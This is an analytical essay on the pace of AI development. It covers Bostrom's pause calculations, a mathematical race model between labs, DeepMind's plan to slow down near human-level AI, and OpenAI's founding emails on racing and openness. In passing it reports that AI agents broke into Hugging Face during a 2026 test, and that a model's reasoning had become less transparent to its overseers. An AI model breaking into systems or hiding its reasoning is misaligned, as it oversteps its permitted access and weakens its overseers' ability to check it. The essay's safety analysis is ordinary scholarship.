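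If AGI is five years away and today's risk of 20 percent falls by a tenth each year until then, Bostrom's best pause once AGI is ready is 3.6 months, exactly as long as the burst lasts. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If he could also choose how fast AGI arrived, he would launch it 1.3 years from now in the 20 percent case, instead of a little over five. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

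This advice assumes that the burst will happen and that someone will be able to stop when it does. The best pause would also be longer if medicine had already cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. In the 50 percent case, it would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1, because fewer people would die during the wait.

Within any population, the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, but not all of them do. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". Bostrom allows that people may judge the risk differently, or care about grandchildren and future generations. He also says that his results don't by themselves support any policy.

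How much risk is acceptable also depends on who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques can then backfire, because they may lower the risk enough for such a person to go ahead.

### The benefits Amodei forecast

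Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is an assumption about what superintelligence could do. Amodei made a more detailed forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought this could make nearly all natural infectious diseases reliably preventable and treatable, cut cancer cases and deaths by at least 95 percent, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and extend the human lifespan to 150 years. He also described a "dream scenario" in which poorer countries' economies grow by 20 percent a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person within a decade.

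Amodei reasoned that a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. One is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei took such delays as a sign that biology is short of talent, and guessed that AI could make these discoveries ten times as often. He stopped short of a hundred times because cells and animals take time to grow and experiments often have to run one after another. Even a very effective drug would need about a year to get through trials.

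Amodei has not moved his forecast later since he made it. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and on that aggressive schedule his list would be complete between 2031 and 2036. In his 2026 follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In September 2026 he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which again means 2031 to 2036. Nobody can check the medical part yet, because he counts the years from when powerful AI arrives.

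If Amodei is right, delaying powerful AI by a year postpones everything on this list by a year. That could mean many millions of deaths, though fewer than the 62 million that occur in a year, since some deaths have other causes and he expected only about half of the health benefits to reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Yet in the same essay he called for pacing, because he thought an extra year or two for alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million of the people now alive, on average. By that measure, a year's delay that cut the risk this much would save more lives than it lost, even if powerful AI would have prevented every death in that year.

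If one lab slows down while its rivals keep going, much less is lost, because patients and customers can still get most of the benefits from the rivals. Amodei thought in 2024 that market forces made many of the benefits seem inevitable. If all the labs slow down together, the benefits arrive later, but no rival takes the lead. The objection about lost benefits is therefore strongest when every lab slows down, which is when the objection about rivals is weakest.

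### A race in which the winner's safety decides everything

Altman used the argument that rivals will not wait when he proposed the project that became OpenAI. Anthropic gave a version of it as a reason for staying at the frontier, and some scaling policies allow for it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race between rival AI developers mathematically.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

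A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose team A has an ability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, both know these figures, and enmity is 1. B loses nothing by cutting its precautions to zero, which gives it a score of 0.6. To stay ahead, A must lower its safety level to 0.2, since 0.8 − 0.2 is 0.6. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, B would rather see A succeed than win with almost no precautions, so A could keep a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would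 be 60 percent.

The sums are different when no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. By cutting its safety a little, by an amount d, a team raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and each extra win is worth s times e to it. The cut also adds d to the danger in the one case in n (for n teams) in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

With µ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Averaged over all the abilities that chance might deal out, with µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

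| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's ability known | Each knows only its own | All abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, because a rival is more likely to be close behind. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the danger rises when teams know more. A leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to match, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to. Frontier labs publish their test scores, so they are probably closest to the last column.

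Some lab employees describe the same pressure. Deseret News (2026) printed comments from some who had signed an open letter asking for a slower pace. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets well-intentioned attention for a moment "before it's right back to the race again". People who sign such a letter are more likely than their colleagues to feel this way, and their comments can't show how much safety a lab gives up.

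### What happens if one team holds back

Armstrong and colleagues study only the equilibrium, but their rules also show what would happen if A refused to race. Suppose A commits to complete safety. Its score falls to −0.2, so B can win with any safety level below 0.8. If B sees this and takes as much care as it can while still winning, the chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to just over 20 percent.

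If B keeps its precautions at zero, disaster is certain. A small increase in A's safety can also be worse than none. If A goes only from 0.2 to 0.3, B has to drop below 0.1 to win, and the chance of disaster rises above 90 percent. Even in a model built to show why teams race, restraint by one team can help or harm, depending on how far it goes and how the rival responds.

A simpler calculation brings in the chance that the lab loses its lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab's AI carries a 20 percent risk at full speed and a 10 percent risk if the lab slows down, and that a rival's AI carries 30 percent. Slowing down lowers the overall risk if the chance of the rival winning as a result is less than

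$$\frac{20-10}{30-10} = 50\%$$

If the rival's risk is only 20 percent, the same as the lab's at full speed, slowing down cannot raise the risk. The rival argument therefore holds only if a rival is close enough to win, would take less care, and does not slow down in response.

### Whether the rival is close, careless and unresponsive

A lab that is ahead can pause for as long as its lead lasts and still finish first. Bostrom calls this burning the lead and finds it relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He thought it unclear which lab was ahead and put any lead at a few months. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Bostrom's 3.6-month pause is shorter than that lead, but a lab's lead over others in the same country may be much smaller.

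A lab's lead may also change. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher points out that a lab one year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. If AI starts to improve itself, the first lab to reach that point could pull ahead by many years' worth of progress. A pause just before that point could then put a lab much further behind than the same pause a year earlier. An outsider trying to establish how close the rivals are would need to test the labs' unreleased models on the same private tasks. They would also need to find out how much each lab's progress depends on copying the leader, because a follower that mostly copies will slow down when the leader does.

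Judging whether the rival would be less careful is harder, because each lab can believe that it is the careful one. In a 2023 article for TIME, Katja Grace compared the labs to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice but decides to sprint anyway, expecting to be more careful than Bob, who might also sprint. The incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt such confidence. Amodei wrote that failures similar to the break-in at Hugging Face, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. An outside comparison of the labs would help, covering how often their models misbehave, what they do when tests go badly, and whether they have ever delayed a valuable product for safety. Whether rivals adopt a careful lab's published safety research would also matter, because adoption makes it less dangerous for that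 lab to come second.

The argument most often takes for granted how rivals would respond. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023) that he would broadly favour the whole world slowing down if someone could enforce it, but was less sure about any single developer doing so. Grace thinks people give up on cooperation too early. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that many people building AI very fast does not prove that it is in their interest. She compares them to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city that believed they held soldiers would gain nothing by hurrying, whatever its neighbours did.

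If rivals come to see the danger that way, some of them will slow down for their own sake. Ord expects this to become easier as AI improves, because people will be able to see what existing systems do instead of having to imagine it, and he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. Amodei has been less hopeful about China. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up quickly and to block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. By 2026 he wanted democratic and authoritarian governments to try to coordinate, though he took seriously how hard it would be to check that the other side complied.

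The most direct evidence would come from watching whether rivals reschedule their own training runs and releases when a lab announces a delay, and whether they spend the time on safety. Between countries, Bostrom suggests a short suspension of large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres stand idle. He warns that weak enforcement would move the work to covert programmes or to the least cooperative states. Enforcement strong enough to prevent that could turn a short pause into a permanent ban, or leave behind a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarian rule.

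## DeepMind: build first and slow down near the end

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build human-level AI. The next year he ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He and Demis Hassabis knew about the danger from the start. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of DeepMind, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the two met at a lecture on AI safety. Their idea was to build first, do what safety research they could along the way, and slow down to make the system safe when it came close to human level.

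### Why Legg would not wait for a theory

Legg made the remark in an interview on the website LessWrong. In the same interview, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2018, a 50 percent chance by 2028 and a 90 percent chance by 2050, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. In 2023, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that the forecast went back to about 2001. He had read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and came to believe that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He estimated that by the 2020s a model could train on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime.

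He was much less sure about the danger. Asked about badly done AI, he put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. A range that wide settles very little about how fast to develop AI, since in Bostrom's calculation for people now alive it can mean no delay or a delay of more than nine years.

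The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they tried to build it. Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level system would work, so they could hardly make one safe. He thought they could make useful progress on some theoretical questions, but he expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without "a concrete and grounded understanding of AGI".

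One reader objected that understanding AGI is not the same as building it. He or she thought people could study a range of designs, verify that the range is safe, and only then explore within it. Later research gives Legg some support, because checking a model's written reasoning requires a model that reasons in writing, and nobody had one in 2011. But his argument shows only that safety researchers need fairly capable systems to study. DeepMind needed the stronger claim that a safety-minded company should try to build the most capable ones.

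In a 2009 blog post about funding safe AGI, Legg criticised the institute where Yudkowsky worked. As he understood it, the institute thought AGI was so dangerous to build that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct design, could be safe. Legg thought that relying on a single, highly constrained project would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organisation, something like a venture capital firm for AGI, that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team made serious progress, the focus would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

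Slowing down near the end works only if the team that breaks through belongs to the parent organisation, because an outside team would have no obligation to stop for safety. Legg expected many outside teams. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarised a talk Legg had given in London two days earlier. In this scenario, many research groups are working on brain-like AGI by the early 2020s. Some get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktop machines of the day. Superintelligence might then appear suddenly. Legg predicted that there would be no practical theory of friendly AI by that time. Wood considered moving researchers from AGI to friendly AI, but judged this very hard because people do AGI research independently in many parts of the world.

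If Legg was right about the other groups, staying out of the field would have delayed AGI very little. In 2011 he thought awareness of the danger was too low, but he called greater awareness a "double edged sword" because, by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and begin an arms race.

Legg still thought in 2023 that safety depended partly on capability. He told Patel that trying to contain a very capable system was probably not a winning strategy, so developers had to make it ethical from the outset. To be ethical, the system would need a good model of the world, a good understanding of ethics and reliable reasoning, and he agreed that these were partly a matter of capabilities. Patel replied that people who worry about alignment accept that the system will understand ethics but doubt that it will care. Legg answered that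 developers should tell the system which principles to follow and then keep checking its reasoning and decisions. Those checks are meant to catch the failure Patel described, but Legg's answer leaves open how to prevent it.

Legg was fairly optimistic that it would work. In the same year he told TIME there was a 70 percent chance that he and others would have solved the problem by 2028. He also put the chance of AGI by then at 50 percent. If these outcomes were independent, the chance of having AGI by 2028 without a solution would be half of 30 percent, or 15 percent. They are probably not independent, and Legg thought more capable systems should make a solution more likely.

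### Hassabis's last stage

For the final stage of AI development, Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to concentrate on creating safe superintelligence, according to *Book review*, an essay on Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby calls this the "singleton" scenario, in which one project builds the technology without competitors. 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), a Chinese article about his departure as chief executive, likens the idea to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together.

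He described part of the plan publicly in January 2017, on a panel at a conference in Asilomar, California. Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* quotes him as saying that the most capable developers should agree on safety protocols, or might agree "that we should verify these systems, and it's going to take 3 years". He thought that would be good. He also wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish", in which developers cut safety because it adds nothing to capability and may even hold it back.

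Under this approach, developers would go at full speed, without delaying the start, until their systems were near human level. They would then hold the systems there while people examined them, which would lengthen the takeoff. Bostrom gave similar advice in 2026, though the pause he thought best was often only months long.

### Knowing when you are near the end

A lab that intends to slow down near human-level AI has to recognize when it is close. The 2011 interviewer asked Legg for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a wide range of games from raw perception and apply what it understood about one game to others. At the end of that year he also predicted that an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language would arrive within eight years. Some LessWrong readers later thought Gato, a 2022 DeepMind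 model that handled images, games and physical actions, roughly fitted that description about three years late, while others weren't sure what would count.

By 2023 Legg no longer believed a single test could identify AGI. He told Patel that he would want a very broad set of tests, after which people would deliberately look for any ordinary mental task that humans can do and the machine can't. If they kept failing to find one, he would conclude that AGI had probably arrived. This is a sensible way to recognise AGI, but it would be too late for a lab that plans to slow down before reaching it.

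People at the leading companies disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed. Legg told the Financial Times that he didn't think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, according to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He kept his estimate of a 50 percent chance by 2028, but now applied it to "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains as a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which could also do things like invent new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. A three-year verification that began at minimal AGI would take up half to all of that time.

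Legg may also have been wrong about the order of events. In 2011 he suspected that the people who understood a human-level system would scale it well beyond human ability before it started improving itself. During that period, people would set the pace and could slow it. But according to Amodei, AI was already speeding up the development of its successors in the summer of 2026, when by Legg's reckoning even minimal AGI had not arrived.

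One answer is to set capability thresholds. Legg told Patel that setting them was sensible, but that "putting concrete things down is quite a hard thing to do". DeepMind later tried to set them in its Frontier Safety Framework.

### A lead to spend, or rivals who agree

Bostrom, who sat on the Asilomar panel with Hassabis, thought the overall speed of AI progress was hard to change. He hoped instead that whoever got there first would have enough of a lead to slow down for a few months. Hassabis's three years is at least four and a half times as long as the lead that the AI Futures Project gives the leading country. A check that long would therefore require agreement among the rivals, because a lab's own lead would allow only a short one.

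The singleton would have made agreement unnecessary, but DeepMind's founders lost the chance of one within six years. OpenAI's founders set up their own lab in 2015 because they feared what DeepMind might do with AGI if it got there first. According to Mallaby, quoted in *Book review*, believers in the singleton saw this as the Fall, the moment when evil entered the garden. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer isn't convinced, and blames Musk and Altman for starting one for reasons that had nothing to do with China. Legg's 2009 talk supports Mallaby, since Legg was predicting many competing groups before DeepMind or OpenAI existed, but it doesn't show that the competition had to be as bitter as it became.

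DeepMind also lost its lead over the newcomers. According to *Book review*, it underestimated around 2019 how much models would gain from scale, and it fell behind for a while. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, reports that Google had been holding back because it assumed the public would not accept tools that make things up, and that Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that people turned out to be far more tolerant. Mallaby concluded that once consumers took to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime".

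In 2023 Hassabis told Mallaby there was "maybe" some hope of agreement, because only a few developers were in the lead and they all knew each other. But by June 2026 he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and was calling for regulation that could keep up (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

Competition may also undermine the close study that the slowdown is meant to allow. In September 2026 two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, wrote that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become worryingly less transparent, and that competitive pressure could weaken companies' incentive to reverse this. According to 凤凰网, the two thought developers could keep building more capable models if they designed them to stay transparent. If developers don't, people who stop near the end to examine a system will see less of its reasoning.

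### The ethics board

The founders also needed the power to slow down their own lab, and they gave up much of it when they sold to Google in 2014. According to *Book review*, they were short of money, Peter Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012, Hassabis disliked spending time on fundraising, and Google could credibly promise enough compute. 新智元 reports that Google accepted all three of the founders' conditions: an independent ethics board, a permanent ban on Google using the technology for military purposes or surveillance, and a good deal of independence for the lab. TBPN Digest describes the board's job as overseeing the deployment of AGI, so in principle some outsiders would have had a say at the stage when Hassabis wanted to slow down.

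The board met once, according to 新智元. Google never published the board's membership and later replaced it with a general set of AI principles. *Book review* describes a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, presumably the same one. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, heard DeepMind's plans and, in Mallaby's telling, used them against Hassabis when they backed OpenAI. The board was supposed to help DeepMind control the last stage, but it may have helped create DeepMind's first big rival.

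DeepMind's leaders then spent several years, up to 2021, trying to regain their independence. 新智元 describes one plan backed by $5 billion, including $1 billion that Hoffman had promised. The board would have had three directors from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and three from outside. DeepMind and the outside directors together could have outvoted Alphabet, for instance on whether to hold back a model. Google refused because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses. Since August 2026, the head of DeepMind has been a senior vice-president who reports to Google's chief executive, so Google now decides whether to slow down near the end.

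### Whether DeepMind sped up capabilities or safety more

Patel asked Legg this question in 2023, and Legg said he didn't know. He recalled how hard it was to hire anyone for safety work in the early years. The first recruit, in about 2013, had already published on AGI safety but agreed to work on it only part-time, because he feared that dropping capabilities research would hurt his career. Legg thought DeepMind, as the first AGI company, had given the subject some credibility by always having a safety group and publishing its papers.

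He also said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities". AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016, had changed some people's minds about AI. But DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that drew a lot of investment into the field. He said researchers about to publish something regularly find that somebody else has a very similar result. Maybe DeepMind had sped things up a bit, but he thought much of it would have happened before long anyway.

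Legg's defence is a reasonable answer to the charge that DeepMind invented things too soon, but it works less well against the charge that it started a race. He was counting research results, but DeepMind's biggest effect on the pace of AI may have been to frighten other people into founding OpenAI. Without DeepMind they might have started later or had less money, though Legg is right that nobody can check. Hassabis has judged himself more harshly. According to TBPN Digest, he told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward.

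## OpenAI's founding in 2015: build it because others will

Sam Altman was asking governments to regulate existing AI labs a few months before he proposed a new one. In early 2015 he published two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody. SMI, he expected, could wipe people out without malice while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", or be so gradual that people barely noticed, and he found it hard to say whether SMI was ten years away or a hundred.

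### A checkpoint, with a regulator behind it

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wanted every government to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). Ideally the rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because a great deal seemed to depend on the first SMI. A new agency would look for groups training such a system, and companies would periodically show the agency what their systems could do.

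He also suggested safeguards that would apply "beyond a certain checkpoint". Developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. The last rule would slow takeoff. For example, a program that can redesign itself in an hour would get through fifty rounds in about two days on its own, but would need nearly a year if a person took a week to check each version.

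Altman wasn't very optimistic that the safeguards would catch anything except accidental errors, because he thought humans would always be the weak link. He didn't say where the checkpoint was or how to recognise it, and labs had to work that out when they wrote capability thresholds into their scaling policies.

He thanked "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)", among others, for reading drafts. It's unclear from this which ideas were Amodei's, but Amodei had read a proposal to tie AI development to safeguards eight years before his own company published the first scaling policy.

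In the post, Altman also responded to people who worried that regulation would slow the United States and let someone else build SMI first. He wrote that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome American companies' huge head start and density of talent, so he thought they could lose some time and still stay ahead.

### What the May email leaves out

By 25 May 2015 he was reasoning differently. In the email to Musk, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator and thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would be paid like the employees of a successful start-up. His argument, with one step that he only implied, runs like this:

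1. Almost certainly, nobody can stop humanity from developing powerful AI.
2. As things stand, Google will probably develop it first.
3. It would be better if somebody else did.
4. So Altman and Musk should gather the best researchers and try to get there before Google.

People may be able to delay AI by five or ten years even if nobody can stop it. Altman's own checkpoint would have caused some delay, and he told Musk that the new lab would support all regulation. But a month later he advised waiting until the lab was under way to release a letter the two had discussed about regulation, and Musk agreed.

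The email also doesn't address whether a new competitor would make Google hurry. Suppose, using invented figures, that Google working alone would run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a more careful lab working alone would run 10 percent. If competition leads each to cut enough precautions to add 10 points, Google's risk rises to 30 percent and the new lab's to 20. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 25 percent, higher than if the careful lab had never opened. The careful lab would have to be certain of winning to bring the risk back to 20 percent. Two years earlier, Armstrong and colleagues had published their race model, in which extra teams usually make disaster more likely.

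Altman did give Musk some reasons in June to think their lab would be better than Google. The lab would use the first general AI for "individual empowerment", which he considered the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built.

The founders feared Google mainly for its power. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, said the whole story began when Google's co-founder Larry Page insulted him by calling him a "specieist". *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Musk also testified that he wanted a "counterpoint" to a company with all the money, computers and talent. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they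 shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis could create one.

A second strong lab is a reasonable response to the fear of dictatorship, since slowing everyone down would have left Google in front. But it does not address the fear in Altman's blog posts, of a machine that nobody controls, nearly as well, because extra time helps against that danger and another competitor may well reduce the time available.

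### The board's "second key"

The founders did plan one safeguard. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October 2015 email in which Altman suggested a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members. The board would be the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous.

By 20 November this had become a proposed rule for the main board, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The board would consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders. In his reply, Musk objected to the legal structure and the pay but didn't mention the rule. The emails don't make clear whether the founders ever put it in the bylaws.

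The rule was much narrower than the checkpoint in Altman's blog post, which applied to development and was backed by a government agency. The rule required the board's consent only for release, and the founders would have held three of the board's five seats. Work inside the lab could continue, as it can during any delayed release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in a test, so a rule about release would not have covered them.

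### Whether to give the technology away

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman and Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted AI to be widespread. Altman expected their work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would be open source and anyone could use it. Levy asked whether that would help a Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He was more afraid of a single AI with nothing to counteract it.

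The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were worried about the wrong danger, because if anyone could control the first superintelligence, that would already be better than he expected. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, since skipping the tests saves years. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give her a lead.

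Alexander argued that publishing everything gives up that lead. If Dr. Good is two years ahead and keeps her work private, she can spend two years on testing. If she publishes as she goes, Dr. Amoral can use her results to switch on a superintelligence while she is still testing. The most careless person then sets the speed of AI research. Alexander accepted that openness would be a good protection against tyranny if AI advanced slowly and were easy to control, but he didn't think that was the case.

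Hassabis was among those who found this persuasive. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his colleagues an email whose sender called their approach "actually very dangerous" and linked to Alexander's post. The sender's name is blacked out in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but The Verge identifies him as Hassabis. He ran the rival lab, so he had other reasons to dislike the plan, but they don't weaken the argument.

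Sutskever answered within the hour and conceded most of it. If takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he said, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

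This was much more guarded than what Altman had told Levy a few weeks before. By March, Brockman was willing to give a Wired fact checker a version of it. He proposed to say that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He still thought that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, and added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

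Waiting until near the end to stop publishing openly has the same weakness as DeepMind's plan to slow down near the end, because the lab has to know when it is close. A fast takeoff, the case Sutskever was answering, gives the least warning. A lab also can't take back what it has already published. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to produce its parkour results. The following January, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, gave about the most direct answer in the emails to whether OpenAI might speed up DeepMind. He wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance almost at once and run it at a scale that OpenAI could not afford.

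### Urgency against DeepMind

Seven weeks after his "Yup", Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" rose every year and would likely pass 10 percent within two or three years. He thought it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. He wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant in six to nine months, so that talented people would take notice. Legg had made a similar estimate, giving human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2018, although he meant AI from any lab.

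Sutskever thought the team could produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a field-altering one would be "harder, riskier, and take longer". In the parts of the exchange that OpenAI later published, neither man mentioned how hurrying might affect safety. If DeepMind had a 10 percent chance of succeeding by 2019, then in the other 90 percent of cases hurrying would shorten the time available for safety research.

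Musk became more worried as the year went on. According to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that DeepMind was playing the Super Bowl while they were playing the Puppy Bowl. In December 2016 he wondered whether making OpenAI a non-profit had been a mistake, partly because it lowered the sense of urgency.

Keeping up then came to require much more computing power. In early 2016 Sutskever had ranked it below ideas in importance. By June 2017 he told Musk that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest computer cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. A month later he predicted that hardware for neural networks would get ten times faster every year for four or five years, making it 10,000 to 100,000 times faster overall. He thought that in as little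 as four years, a lab with the right algorithm might run an experiment overnight and have an actual chance of "waking up to AGI", though finding the algorithm could take another two to four years.

Sutskever warned that the world was not prepared for this, then listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI: the best results in the field each year, an increase from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, more staff, and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". The list doesn't include safety research. A big enough advantage might have let OpenAI slow down near the end and still build AGI first, but Sutskever didn't give this as his reason for wanting one. He wrote of a chance to set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born", which could include safety or could simply mean being first. His reasoning, that faster hardware was coming whatever OpenAI did and so OpenAI should have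 more of it than anyone else, resembles Altman's in May 2015.

In January 2018 Musk said that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that night with a plan for a massive data centre, custom hardware and growth from about 40 employees at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. The same email contains the clearest refusal to race in the correspondence. Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". He put this under the heading of keeping the moral high ground, which he called the lab's biggest tool.

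The two halves of the email are compatible if OpenAI could go fast now and stop racing later, and OpenAI promised the second half in its charter that April. They also fit Brockman's belief that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. He was wrong, and in 2026 Amodei was still asking for another year or two to work on alignment.

### Objections from inside

At least one person close to the founders wanted to slow down DeepMind. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who acted as a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, pleaded with Musk by text message to find a way to slow Hassabis. She thought a good future was very unlikely otherwise, and called slowing him "the only nonnegotiable net good action I can see". Musk doubted he could do so in a meaningful way. Slowing DeepMind alone would have delayed AGI only until the next-fastest lab built it, so the benefit depended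 on that lab being safer. A year earlier, Hassabis had said publicly that he would welcome a three-year check agreed among the leading developers, which would have slowed all of them.

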